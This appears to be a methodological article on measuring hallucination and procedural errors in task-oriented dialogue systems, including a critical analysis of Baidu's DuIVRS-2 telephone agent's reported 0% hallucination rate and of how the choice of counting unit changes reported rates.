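| Method | Average error in turns | Altered dialogues flagged | False alarms on sound dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the first turn | 5.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Streaming detectors | 1.9–2.2 | 93–95% | 12–16% |
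| Language models without the workflow | 4.5–6.5 | 72–83% | 10–30% |
| Language models with the workflow | 1.8–2.6 | 93–97% | 17–82% |

These counts include the user's turns, so an error of two turns means missing by about one assistant reply. Without the workflow, two of the five language models had larger errors than a program that always names the first turn. With the workflow, the models were about as good as the streaming detectors at finding the right turn, though one model flagged 82% of sound dialogues.

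The workflow may not account for all of that improvement, because the prompts also differed. The prompt without the workflow told the models to look for contradictions, ignored constraints and unsupported actions, while the prompt with it told them to find a step that wasn't reachable from the previous one. A model asked to find contradictions shouldn't be expected to notice that the assistant asked its questions in the wrong order. The five models have between 20 and 70 billion parameters and were given no examples, so stronger models may well do better.

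The averages hide large differences between types of deviation. The streaming detectors were off by only 0.9 to 1.7 turns for the first three types, but by about 4 for conflicting constraints, probably because one extra confirmation looks much like an ordinary turn.

False alarms are the bigger problem when estimating a rate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 real conversations go off track. A detector that flags 94% of those and 12% of the rest will flag 47 bad conversations and 114 good ones, so the estimated rate would be 16% when the true rate is 5%. The researchers had set the threshold to allow about 5% false alarms on the training dialogues, but false alarms rose to at least 12% even on new dialogues from the same source. Those results come from the best of seven embedding models. Across all seven, false alarms ranged from 3% to 46%, and the model with the fewest was also the worst at locating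 the deviation.

Tool calls seem especially difficult to judge. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the earliest step whose correction would have made an agent's final answer right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it in 41.1% of cases. When the fault was in the use of a tool, five commercial models averaged 11.6%, compared with 7.2% for random guessing. The researchers had discarded every case on which four language models agreed, so the remaining cases were harder than a random sample would be. The models tested date from 2025.

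### Why similar content can hide a different process

Flagging conversations that look different from a good one might take less work, but it can miss errors and flag sound conversations. A booking that goes wrong usually has the same subject, the same names and much of the same vocabulary as one that goes right. Two sound conversations can also look different because one user wants Kestrel and the other wants Bellini's.

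Burdisso and colleagues tested this by checking whether a measure could rank the four altered versions of a dialogue. The version that goes wrong at the first turn should be furthest from the original, and the one that goes wrong last should be nearest. They scored the ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random ones. Four versions make six pairs, so a ranking with one pair in the wrong order scores (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

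When an embedding model summarised each dialogue as a single list of numbers, the average score was between 0.52 and 0.75, depending on the model. FlowScore, the researchers' own measure, matches each turn to the most similar turn in the other dialogue and averages the similarities in both directions. This raised the scores to between 0.81 and 0.85. The score rose most, from 0.52 to 0.81, with Qwen3-Embedding, a model that is good at representing meaning.

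The paper correctly concludes that similarity of content is different from similarity of process, but FlowScore is only partial evidence for this because, as the researchers acknowledge, this version ignores the order of the turns. If an assistant said the same sentences in reverse order, FlowScore would give a distance of zero.

Another of their measures, FlowKL, does model which step follows which. It compares whole sets of dialogues, such as last month's with this month's. When the order of steps was corrupted, FlowKL scored 0.90, compared with 0.79 and 0.76 for two existing measures. However, the three were statistically indistinguishable across all types of deviation.

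### Whether to call it hallucination

Hudeček and Dušek would not have called most of these faults hallucinations. They read about 20 dialogues from each model that had failed an automatic test, and sorted the errors into two groups. They classed invalid structure as "prompt-recoverable", meaning that better instructions would probably fix it, and hallucination, such as offering a restaurant that isn't in the database, as "inherent", meaning that they probably wouldn't. Hallucination appeared in about 10–20% of the dialogues they read, but the rate could be quite different if dialogues that passed the test were included.

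The best argument for this narrower usage is that a hallucination should involve a false claim. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, write C(y) for the claims in an output y that the user can observe. The output hallucinates if and only if

there is a claim c in C(y) that is false

according to a stated source of truth. Their definition deliberately excludes planning errors. It also keeps together faults that have something in common, whereas a missing bracket and an invented restaurant have different causes and different remedies. *HalluWorld* (2026) makes a similar point about misreading a fact and misremembering an earlier decision, which share a name but need different forms of mitigation.

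The argument for the broader usage is that these failures are no easier for users to see than false facts. An assistant that follows the wrong procedure still sounds fluent and plausible, and Burdisso and colleagues point out that it will pass tests of factual accuracy. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) add that an agent can reach a correct answer by an unsound procedure. Their classification of hallucinations in legal agents includes skipped steps and calls to the wrong tool as well as invented court cases.

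The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Liu, Gangal and colleagues allow a state machine to be the source of truth, and they include implied claims in their description of hallucination. "How many people will be eating?" arguably implies that the user has accepted a restaurant, which is false. On this reading, some structural deviations are hallucinations in the narrow sense, while others, such as a missing bracket, are not because they imply nothing. The call for "BOND-1" is harder to classify because users don't normally see function calls, though they do see the false report that follows.

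Researchers who use the word broadly also disagree with each other. *AgentHallu* includes missing and unnecessary tool calls in its classification, but it counts a run as hallucinated only if the final answer is wrong. If an assistant skipped a required confirmation but still booked the right table, DialFork would count the run as a hallucination and *AgentHallu* would not. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) uses DialFork's term "procedural hallucination" differently, to mean a model's failure to give an answer that is plainly recoverable from its prompt. An example is a model that answers "Indian" when its prompt states that Kestrel serves British food, which most dialogue researchers would call a contradiction of the context.

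The two kinds of fault need separate counts, whichever word an evaluator prefers. Zhou and colleagues report them separately, and a combined rate would hide part of what they found for GPT-5.4 in two agent frameworks (the software that organises the model's steps).

| Share of runs with at least one | LawThinker | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|
| Error of legal content | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| Error of procedure | 46.2% | 66.6% |
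| Either | 90.9% | 92.0% |

The rates are high partly because the researchers kept closed-ended questions only if six other models had failed them on every attempt. Procedural errors were about 20 points more common in the second framework, but the combined rate rose by only about one point because nearly every run already contained an error in legal content.

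## Applying both tests to one system: Baidu's telephone agent

DuIVRS-2, the agent that phones businesses for Baidu Maps, has a published hallucination rate of 0%. Zhang and colleagues count an output as a hallucination if it contradicts the context or falls outside the set of candidate replies, but their annotators checked the full system only for replies outside the set. The 0% therefore means that the agent always chose a reply from the set. It does not measure how often the agent contradicted what a business owner had just told it.

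### How the agent chooses a reply

The replies come from the agent's predecessor. *DuIVRS* (Huang, Wang and Wang, 2022) describes this earlier system, which followed a decision tree. It asked for the business's name, then whether the business was open, then its opening and closing times. Each step had fixed question templates, and if an answer didn't provide the information, the system asked the same question once more. By the end of 2021 it had made 140 million calls.

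Zhang and colleagues built the FSM from years of call logs, turning the old system's response templates into states and the owners' replies into transitions. The model's prompt lists the permitted replies as lettered options and gives the business's name and address.

In a published training example, the agent asks whether it has reached ABC cake shop, and the owner answers, "Yes, who is that?" The prompt offers nine replies, including these four.

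| Option | Reply | Does it suit the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| A | "... Am I reaching ABC cake shop?" | No, the owner has just confirmed this |
| C | "Have you changed name, or closed?" | No, the owner has just confirmed the name |
| E | "This is Baidu Maps. Are you still operating?" | Yes |
| I | "Sorry to interrupt, have a good day, bye." | No, the agent has learned almost nothing yet |

Here, the model learns to write a sentence of reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), and then the letter E. The reasoning is that the owner has confirmed the name and asked who is calling. The model has fewer than two billion parameters because the agent must reply within about 200 milliseconds or the owner may hang up. Zhang and colleagues began the project in 2023, so their rates may not apply to the much larger models available now.

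### Two variants and two different tests

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler variants. Direct-SFT writes its next question freely instead of selecting one. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training a model on examples of the right output.) The other variant, w/o-CoT, receives the list of options but picks a letter without reasoning first.

| Version | What annotators looked for | Hallucination rate | Responses judged correct |
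|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Outputs that are not on the list | 0% | 77.18% |
| Direct-SFT | Questions unconnected to what the owner said, and invented details | 1.30% | 60.80% |
| w/o-CoT | Outputs that are not on the list | 2.08% | 39.00% |

Direct-SFT's lower hallucination rate doesn't show that writing freely causes fewer hallucinations than selecting without reasoning, because the annotators looked for different faults in the two variants. They could have flagged a Direct-SFT question for ignoring the owner's answer, but they would have passed a w/o-CoT question with the same problem if it was on the list.

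There was probably a practical reason for using two tests. A strict check against the list would reject harmless rewordings. For example, Direct-SFT might write "Are you open at the moment?" when the list has "Are you still operating?" But annotators could have judged whether each question Direct-SFT wrote meant the same as one of the options. They could also have checked the full system's replies against the conversation, which needs no special preparation.

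The test for Direct-SFT doesn't strictly test for contradiction either. An invented detail is unsupported but may not conflict with anything, and an unconnected question may be irrelevant without being inconsistent. The 1.30% therefore mixes several faults, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of each the annotators found.

### Four combinations

An output can fail one test, both or neither. This table combines outputs from the restaurant assistant with the two hallucinations that Zhang and colleagues give as examples.

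| | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not contradict the context** | "Kestrel is a cheap British restaurant in the north." | "How many people will be eating?" before the user has accepted a restaurant; Baidu's question about parking; Baidu's option "D" |
| **Contradicts the context** | "No restaurant matches your request. Would you like to try another area?" | "Saffron Yard is a cheap Indian restaurant in the north." |

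The question about parking came from Direct-SFT, which was supposed to confirm a shop's name and business hours. After the owner confirmed the name, the model's next output was "Do you offer parking services?" Zhang and colleagues label this a semantic contradiction, but the owner had said nothing about parking, so the question doesn't conflict with anything in the conversation. It departs from the agent's task, which makes it closer to the procedural faults in DialFork. The question was presumably not among the FSM's options, so checking it against that list would have caught it.

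The FSM allowed three questions about business hours, labelled A to C, and the w/o-CoT model answered "D". Since "D" matches none of the options, the answer has no content that could be true or false. The error resembles a function call with an invalid value, and a line of ordinary code could detect it.

Neither published example contradicts its context, although contradiction is the first half of the definition. With the test used for the full system, annotators could find only outputs in the right-hand column, so they would have missed a reply like the false "No restaurant matches."

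A case from DuIVRS-2's training shows how this could happen on a real call. When the agent asked an owner to confirm the business's name, the owner replied that they were "not there anymore". The agent reasoned that the business had changed its name, thanked the owner and said goodbye. A polite goodbye is one of the agent's standard replies, so it would probably pass a check against the list. The misreading is in the reasoning, which the owner never hears. The definition doesn't cover reasoning, because it applies only to queries. Of the two larger models grading the agent's outputs at this stage, one identified the mistake and the other accepted the response with a confidence of 0.99.

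### Most wrong responses are not counted

The shares of correct responses come from a separate evaluation. Zhang and colleagues built three test sets from owners' replies in the old system's logs. One kept the natural frequency of each reply, one gave every distinct reply an equal chance of being selected, and one contained long or complicated replies. Human annotators judged the next response, considering both the reasoning and the question. The percentages in the table are averages over the three sets.

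By this measure, 22.8% of the full system's responses were wrong, compared with 39.2% of Direct-SFT's and 61.0% of w/o-CoT's. If the same proportions held in the sample used to measure hallucination rates, only about one in thirty of each variant's wrong responses counted as a hallucination, and none of the full system's did.

That calculation is rough. Zhang and colleagues say the hallucination rates come from "sampled interactions", but not how many or which replies they sampled. The choice of replies could matter a lot, since w/o-CoT was right 44% of the time on ordinary replies but only 28% of the time on complicated ones. They also don't explain how annotators judged w/o-CoT's reasoning when it doesn't write any.

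Still, the gap is far too large for these uncertainties to explain. Many wrong responses may be poor choices, such as asking a question the owner has already answered or ending a call too soon, and an evaluator could reasonably not count these as hallucinations. But some wrong responses could be real contradictions, and the published rates don't show how many.

It is possible to put limits on the answer. Under the published definition, the rate should be

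hallucination rate = (contradictory outputs + outputs not permitted − outputs that are both) / all outputs

For the full system, the annotators found no unpermitted outputs, so the hallucination rate depends only on the number of contradictory ones. Annotators would presumably have judged any contradictory response to be wrong. The rate is therefore between 0% and about 23%, assuming that the two evaluations used similar conversations. By the same reasoning, the rate for w/o-CoT is between 2% and 61%.

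A program that chose a letter at random from the list would have a hallucination rate of 0%, the same as the full system's, but in the cake shop example it would choose the best reply only one time in nine. Zhang and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that the model reliably produces a valid letter, which is narrower than the claim in their abstract that their method "effectively eliminates hallucinations". Reliably producing a valid letter is still useful on a live call, where an invalid one would leave the agent with nothing to say.

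### Getting zero by construction

Developers can guarantee a valid letter without any training by using constrained decoding, which removes the forbidden options from the model's written output and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Williams and colleagues' action mask does the same for dialogue actions.

Suppose that the list contains A, B and C, that A is the right reply, and that the model assigns these probabilities.

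| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| D (not on the list) | 0.10 | 0 |

The model can no longer answer "D", so its rate of structural deviation is zero. But B is still one and a half times as likely as A, so a system that always picks the most likely option will give the same wrong reply as before.

The restriction can change that system's reply only when its first choice was not on the list, which happened 2.08% of the time for w/o-CoT. Even if all of those replies became correct, its share of correct responses would rise only from 39% to about 41%, again assuming similar samples. With the restriction, w/o-CoT would have the same hallucination rate as the full system, but most of its responses would still be wrong.

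Constrained decoding can help more when invalid outputs are common. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can't make the right answer less likely if the prompt, reasoning and expected format stay the same and the right answer is allowed. In the paper's experiments, ruling out invalid answers improved accuracy by up to 17.4%. One task was to join the last letters of four names, and the constraint forced the model to give exactly four letters.

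A system can also improve considerably and still be wrong most of the time. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on writing code that calls online services such as Google Calendar. Constrained decoding based on each service's official specification eliminated invented addresses and arguments in every test. It also made every model more accurate on the main set of 395 tasks, but on average only 28% of the calls were correct when the models wrote the whole call, and 57% when the prompt contained the right address.

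Customer service offers a closer comparison. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging Tasks?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) tested nine "decision models", which choose an answer from a given list and return a probability for each option. On six tasks using data from real business calls, such as identifying why a customer had phoned, the models' average accuracy ranged from 61% to 76%. An evaluator who counted only answers outside the list as hallucinations would have recorded none.

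### When the right reply is missing

Nguyen and colleagues' proof requires the right answer to be on the list, which isn't guaranteed on a telephone call. An owner might say something the designers didn't anticipate, just as a user might ask the restaurant assistant about parking. A system restricted to its list must then give an unsuitable reply, which will still pass a check against the list.

The nine options in the cake shop example don't include "none of these", and adding it would help only if the model selected it when nothing else fit. Laskar and colleagues tested how well models identify what a customer wants. Some requests matched none of the listed intents, and the models could label them that way. Eight of the nine models did so for only 6–27% of these requests. Google's Gemini-Decision-1 did so for 87%, so choosing from a list doesn't inherently cause this weakness.

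Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, created the problem deliberately by deleting the correct answer from multiple-choice mathematics questions. They told the models to abstain if no option was valid and warned of a penalty for choosing a wrong one. The nine models still chose a wrong option in 9.9–52.2% of cases. Lack of knowledge explains only part of this, because the models also chose wrong options on questions they had answered correctly every time when the right option was present.

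### Why the order of reasoning and restriction matters

Small models like the one in DuIVRS-2 may have trouble working out an answer and meeting a strict format at the same time. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on simple problems in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. Ray compared asking for a data format in the prompt with enforcing one through constrained decoding.

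| | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 61.5% | 100% |
| Correct answer | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid format but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

An evaluator who measured only validity would have reported a large improvement. One of the three models did become more accurate, so enforcement isn't always harmful. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most losses of this kind to differences in the prompt and the output format, not to the removal of invalid outputs.

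In a second test, one of these models had to turn meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with either method, but enforcement reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations that calendar software would accept, such as 180 minutes for a half-hour meeting.

Ray recommends letting the model reason freely and restricting only the final answer. DuIVRS-2 likewise writes its reasoning before it gives a letter. The low score of w/o-CoT, which has to give a letter immediately, is consistent with Ray's advice.

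### Other differences between the versions

The full system also had more training than the variants. All versions in the hallucination comparison began with a training set of 5,000 dialogues, but the full system then went through several more rounds of training. In each round, it produced new responses, two larger models graded them, and people corrected the cases where the two models disagreed. The system then trained on the accepted responses, with 5,000 additional samples per round.

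Zhang and colleagues also tested the complete design before these rounds, and annotators judged 68.35% of its responses correct. This figure divides the full system's advantage into two parts.

| Compared with | Advantage before the extra rounds | Added by the extra rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-SFT | 7.6 points | 8.8 points | 16.4 points |
| w/o-CoT | 29.4 points | 8.8 points | 38.2 points |

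More than half of the advantage over Direct-SFT came from the extra rounds. Their effect on the hallucination rate can't be calculated, because Zhang and colleagues don't report a rate for the complete design before those rounds. Repeated training on accepted responses could teach a model to stop answering "D" even without written reasoning.

The paper attributes the 0% to "selective generation", its name for choosing from a list. But w/o-CoT also chooses from a list, and it had the highest rate of the three. The reasoning step and the extra training are more likely explanations for the difference between 2.08% and 0%.

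The deployed agent also has a fallback for model outputs that aren't on the list. It repeats its last valid response up to three times, then returns to the original question if the invalid outputs continue. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the fallback was active when annotators judged the full system. If it was, and the annotators saw only what the agent said aloud, they could not have found any of the model's invalid outputs.

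Zhang and colleagues also say that the FSM guides the deployed agent "via constrained decoding". If the software blocked every option outside the list, the fallback for such outputs would never run. They may be using the term loosely to mean that the prompt contains the list. An evaluator would need the model's raw outputs, before any blocking or replacement, to determine how much of the 0% is due to the model itself.

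The fallback makes the owner hear the same question again. The hallucination rate doesn't capture this repetition, but Baidu's measure of performance on live calls does. This measure, the task success rate, is the number of pieces of information obtained divided by the number of questions asked. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the old system asked five questions and obtained four pieces of information, for a rate of 80%. One more repetition would have lowered it to 4/6, or 67%. During a two-month trial, DuIVRS-2 achieved 83.9%, compared with 79.9% for its predecessor and 89.6% for human callers.

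## Choosing what to count and per what unit

A system's hallucination rate depends on where in the system evaluators look for faults, which faults they count, and what they divide by. These choices can make the rate for the same conversation 0% or 100%. Baidu, for example, calculates its telephone agent's hallucination rate per output but its task success rate per question asked.

### Measuring each module separately

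Pan and colleagues measured hallucination in each of the four pipeline modules. They took 500 samples from MultiWOZ, 100 each for restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and attractions, and had ChatGPT do the work of each module. Three people labelled every output, and the majority decided whether it contained a hallucination.

| Module | Hallucinated outputs | Rate | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
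| Domain detector | 30 of 500 | 6.0% | The user wants a taxi to a museum, and ChatGPT outputs "attraction" |
| State tracker | 85 of 500 | 17.0% | The user asks about a gallery called Kettle's Yard, and ChatGPT records it as the area |
| Dialogue policy | 144 of 500 | 28.8% | The search finds no suitable restaurant, and ChatGPT outputs recommend(food=Middle Eastern) |
| Response generator | 88 of 500 | 17.6% | The act is request(area), and ChatGPT writes that it has several cheap guesthouses |

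The study dates from 2024, so these rates are out of date. They also can't be combined into a rate for a whole system. Each module apparently received the dataset's correct input instead of the previous module's output, so the 17.6% covers only responses where the generator itself introduced the fault. Pan and colleagues don't report how often two modules failed on the same sample, so the share of samples with at least one fault could be anywhere from 28.8% to 69.4%.

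They also tested whether software could replace the human labellers. Their own detector, which they trained on artificially mismatched outputs, judged 82.7% of the dialogue states correctly, 70.1% of the acts and 81.4% of the responses. But a program that always answered "no hallucination" would have scored 83.0%, 71.2% and 82.4%. The detector beat that program only on domains, by about two percentage points, and GPT-4 didn't beat the program on any module.

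### Errors and hallucinations

Some of these faults may not be hallucinations. A domain detector picks from a short list, and usually only one answer is right. Every wrong answer conflicts with what the user asked for, so the module's hallucination rate is the same as its error rate, and calling the taxi mistake a misclassification would be just as informative.

The dialogue policy is different because several acts can be reasonable at the same point. If the dataset's act offers Kestrel but the model asks for confirmation, the mismatch isn't a hallucination.

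In the published example, the dataset's act is to tell the user that there is no Middle Eastern restaurant and ask for another type of food. Pan and colleagues call ChatGPT's act a fabricated recommendation. The label seems fair because a recommendation implies that there is something to recommend, even if the act doesn't name a restaurant. Asking whether the user would consider another part of town would have been unexpected but sensible. Pan and colleagues don't explain how the labellers treated such acts, so some of the 144 may be reasonable choices.

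A practical test is to ask the annotator to name the piece of context that the output contradicts or goes beyond. If they can't, the output may still be a bad choice, but it belongs in another category.

*InstructTODS* (Chung, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2023) separates incorrect from hallucinated information. In the system it describes, a language model summarises what the user wants, writes a database query and answers from the result. An expert sorted the pieces of information in 50 responses into correct, incorrect and hallucinated. About 11% of the pieces were hallucinated, half the share for a simpler version that received the whole database in its prompt. Times and addresses were especially prone to hallucination.

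Chung and colleagues note that a response can be incorrect because the database query failed, even though the model invented nothing. Their rates are imprecise because they come from one annotator and 50 responses, but the distinction helps developers. Incorrect information suggests a problem with the query, and hallucinated information suggests a problem with how the model writes its answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of general chat, also excludes retrieval and reasoning errors from hallucination because they reflect different abilities.

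### How an early fault spreads

Suppose the user asks the restaurant assistant for somewhere cheap in the north, but the state tracker records price=expensive. The search returns Saffron Yard. The policy selects inform(name=Saffron Yard, food=Indian, area=north), and the generator writes "Saffron Yard is an Indian restaurant in the north." The sentence is true and faithful to the search result, but the user will probably assume that Saffron Yard is cheap.

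| What the evaluator checks | What they compare it with | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue state | The conversation | One hallucinated value, price=expensive |
| Dialogue act | The state and the search result | No fault |
| Response | The dialogue act | No fault |
| Response | The conversation and the search result | A fault only if offering a restaurant implies that it fits the request |
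| Completed booking | The user's request | Failure |

With Chung and colleagues' categories, an evaluator would probably call this recommendation incorrect but not hallucinated.

Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, describes the same blind spot in systems that retrieve documents over several steps. Write c(i) for the output of step i. A check on the next step passes if

P(c(i+1) | c(i)) > τ

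where τ is a threshold. In words, the output has to fit the input that the step received. If c(i) is wrong and the next step follows it faithfully, the check passes. Mishra presents this as a lemma, but it follows almost directly from the definition of a cascading hallucination, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Checking values against the schema wouldn't help either, because "expensive" is a valid price. In experiments with the state tracker introduced in *Diable* (2023), invalid states made up less than 2% of the mistakes.

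A wrong value can also last for the rest of the conversation, because many state trackers build each state by updating the previous one. *Efficient Dialogue State Tracking by Selectively Overwriting Memory* (2019) reports that the tracker's state was wrong at 47% of turns when it updated its own previous state, but at 19% when researchers supplied the correct previous state.

In *Improving Dialogue State Tracking through Combinatorial Search for In-Context Examples*, Pyun, Park and Jo (2025) found that carried-over errors were also more common than new ones in more recent language models. They also separate missing values from hallucinated ones. The Kettle's Yard output would probably count as both, since it lacks the gallery's name and gives a false area.

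A count of every wrong state may consist mostly of errors carried over from earlier turns. Counting only new errors better shows where the system needs repair. Another option is to count only the earliest step that led to the wrong final outcome, which *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) calls the root-cause error. Identifying it requires judging what caused the failure, and the researchers used a language model to do this. In some cases there was no root-cause error to find, because the agent fabricated its answer after a search with no detectable errors.

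Many errors don't make a dialogue fail. Experts tested the booking system described in *AuGPT* (2021) in 130 dialogues. They found at least one error in 50 of them, most often a hallucinated value, but only 17 dialogues failed.

Users also miss faults that matter. Paid workers who talked to a closely related version of that system judged 82.6% of their dialogues successful, but the success rate was only 62.0% when the organisers checked the system's information against the database.

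### Values, turns and dialogues

Suppose the user accepts Saffron Yard, and the assistant asks for the number of people and the time, then books the table. The assistant has taken four turns, starting with its question about food. The state tracker made one mistake, at the beginning, and nobody corrected it.

| What the evaluator counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Responses that contradict the search result | 0 of 4 (0%) |
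| Wrong values in the final state | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Turns with a new error in the state | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Responses that offer or book an unsuitable restaurant | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Turns with a wrong state | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Dialogues with a fault | 1 of 1 (100%) |

Rates per dialogue tend to be higher than rates per turn because one bad turn is enough to count the whole dialogue. If each turn has a probability p of containing a hallucination, and the turns are independent, then the chance of at least one in n turns is

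1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each turn independently has probability p of containing a hallucination, the chance that a dialogue of n turns contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 5% per turn, 34% of eight-turn dialogues and 64% of twenty-turn dialogues would contain at least one. A system that handles longer tasks can therefore have a higher rate per dialogue than one that handles shorter tasks, even if their rates per turn are the same.

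The formula also applies to the values within one output. A domain is a single value, but the correct act in Pan and colleagues' Prezzo example contains five. If each value had a 6% chance of being wrong, a state with three values would be wrong 17% of the time and an act with five values 27% of the time. Pan and colleagues found similar rates, 17.0% for states and 28.8% for acts, and attribute the higher rates to complicated schemas and inputs. The match may be partly luck, since outputs vary in length, but length alone could explain much of the difference between modules.

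Reporting hallucinations both per conversation and per turn helps rule out length as the explanation for a difference. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations between people and AI assistants with 1,856 in which a language model played the user. The conversations with people were longer, averaging 4.4 exchanges rather than 3.8, so length alone might have explained their higher rate of hallucination per conversation. But their rate per turn was also higher.

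That doesn't prove that people provoke more hallucinations than simulated users do, because the human participants labelled their own conversations, whereas outside annotators labelled the simulated ones. The human participants and simulated users also talked to different selections of assistants.

Another possible unit is the number of turns before the first error. *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis* (2020) reports it alongside accuracy per turn and per dialogue. This measure suits systems that rarely recover from a mistake, and it resembles the task Burdisso and colleagues gave their detectors, which was to find the first turn that goes off track.

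An average can combine rates measured in different units without making the difference obvious. Fan and colleagues calculate hallucination rates per claim for questions about law, research and medicine, but per response for programming, where one invented function makes the whole response count as hallucinated. Their overall average for the best configuration, 30.2%, combines all four rates.

### Hallucinations that come together

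Turns in the same dialogue are unlikely to be independent. This can be checked with figures from *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025). Its dataset, AuthenHallu, contains 400 general chats from 2023, each with two exchanges between a person and a language model. Human annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 exchanges (31.4%) and in 163 of the 400 dialogues (40.8%).

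If the exchanges were independent, the rate per dialogue would be 1 − (1 − 0.314)², or about 53%. A dialogue with two hallucinated exchanges adds two to the count of exchanges but only one to the count of dialogues, so from the published totals there must be 251 − 163 = 88 such dialogues.

| Hallucinated exchanges in the dialogue | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 188 | 237 |
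| One | 172 | 75 |
| Two | 39 | 88 |

An exchange contained a hallucination 70% of the time when the other exchange in the dialogue did, but only 14% of the time when the other was sound.

Differences in difficulty between topics explain only part of this. The highest rates were 60%, for mathematics and for dates and times. If exchanges were independent within each topic and no topic had a rate above 60%, at most 0.60 × 0.314 × 400, or about 75 dialogues, would have two hallucinated exchanges.

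The chats came from 25 models, some probably much less reliable than others. Models also repeat errors. Fan and colleagues found that 3–20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones.

Because of this clustering, a published rate per turn, p, can't simply be converted into a rate per dialogue. If every dialogue has n turns, the rate per dialogue could be as low as p, when every turn of each affected dialogue contains a hallucination, or as high as n × p (up to 100%), when hallucinations are spread as widely as possible. For AuthenHallu, that range is 31.4% to 62.8%. The observed 40.8% means that fewer dialogues contained a hallucination than if hallucinations occurred independently, but a larger share of those dialogues contained two.

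Clustering also reduces how much evidence a sample contains. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent observations as

N / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where N is the total number of turns, n is the number per dialogue and r is the correlation between turns in the same dialogue. In AuthenHallu, r is about 0.56, so its 800 exchanges are worth only about 510 independent ones. Judging one exchange from each of 800 dialogues would have given a more precise rate.

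The rates and the amount of clustering may not carry over to task-oriented systems. Most of the hallucinations in AuthenHallu conflicted with facts about the world, and only nine of the 251 were classified as contradicting the context. Clustering could well be stronger in a booking system, where a wrong dialogue state can affect every later turn. The constraint satisfaction results also differ from what independent errors would produce. If 42% of variables are right and a dialogue has about ten, independent errors would leave almost no dialogues fully consistent, but 14% were.

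### Matching the rate to the decision

The denominator should include every unit in which the fault could have occurred. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of AI agents in conversations with several subtasks, a keyword search found allegations of unsupported content in 7.3% of failed first subtasks and 16.5% of failed follow-ups. These rates exclude successful subtasks, where unsupported content could also have occurred, so they don't measure how common it is across all subtasks.

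Those percentages leave out subtasks that succeeded. If follow-ups failed half as often as first subtasks, such allegations would be nearly equally common across all follow-ups and all first subtasks. A rate calculated only over turns where a database search failed has the same limitation.

A denominator can also be too broad if it includes turns that can't misstate a fact from the database, such as "What time would you like to eat?" If half of a system's turns are questions like this and the rest state facts, a hallucination rate of 5% across all turns is the same as 10% across the turns that state facts.

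A simple rule is to count the faults that the decision could prevent, in the unit that matters to the decision, and divide by the number of units where such a fault was possible.

| Decision | Faults to count | Unit | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which module to repair first | New faults when the module receives correct input | Module output, or value if outputs differ in length | All of that module's outputs or values |
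| Whether to release the system | All faults that affect the user, including carried-over ones | Dialogue | All dialogues, including those the user abandoned |
| Whether the model misreports search results | Values that the results contradict or don't support | Value | All database values stated in responses |

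## Running the human annotation

Once evaluators have chosen what to count, a program can do part of the labelling for the restaurant assistant, because checking whether a reply is on a list takes no judgement. People have to do the rest, and the hallucination rate they report will depend on what they see, how the question is worded and what they already know about the system.

### What to show the annotators

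| Check | What the judge needs | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions and unsupported content | The conversation so far, the function call, the search results and the reply | A person |
| Replies outside the candidate set | The permitted replies and the model's raw output | A program |
| Steps out of order, or the wrong goal | The workflow and the whole conversation | A person |

If the model writes its replies freely, a person has to do the second check too.

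People should check every sampled reply for contradictions, including those that pass the program's check. Baidu's annotators skipped this step for the full system. Hiding the list of permitted replies during this check may also help, because an annotator could assume that any reply on the list must be correct.

Annotators need both the function call and access to the knowledge base to catch invented identifiers such as "KESTREL-1", because the reply may be consistent with the empty search result.

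### Wording the question

Annotators tend to agree more when questions are narrow. In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a study of medical conversations with AI agents, two annotators read 60 dialogues. They agreed in all 60 on whether the agent had asked a particular question about eye redness. They agreed in 55 on whether the agent had covered the information it was supposed to provide, and differed mainly over how strictly to apply the criteria for escalating a case. Evaluators can break a workflow into questions about single steps, such as "Did the assistant ask how many people were coming before it booked the table?"

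Questions about hallucination are usually broader. In *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024) had five people label each of 4,000 machine-written translations, paraphrases and definitions by answering yes or no to the question "Does the following AI output only contain information supported by the Reference?" The five were split on 29–32% of items, depending on the part of the dataset. For one such item, the answer depended on whether a "cigarette" has to contain tobacco.

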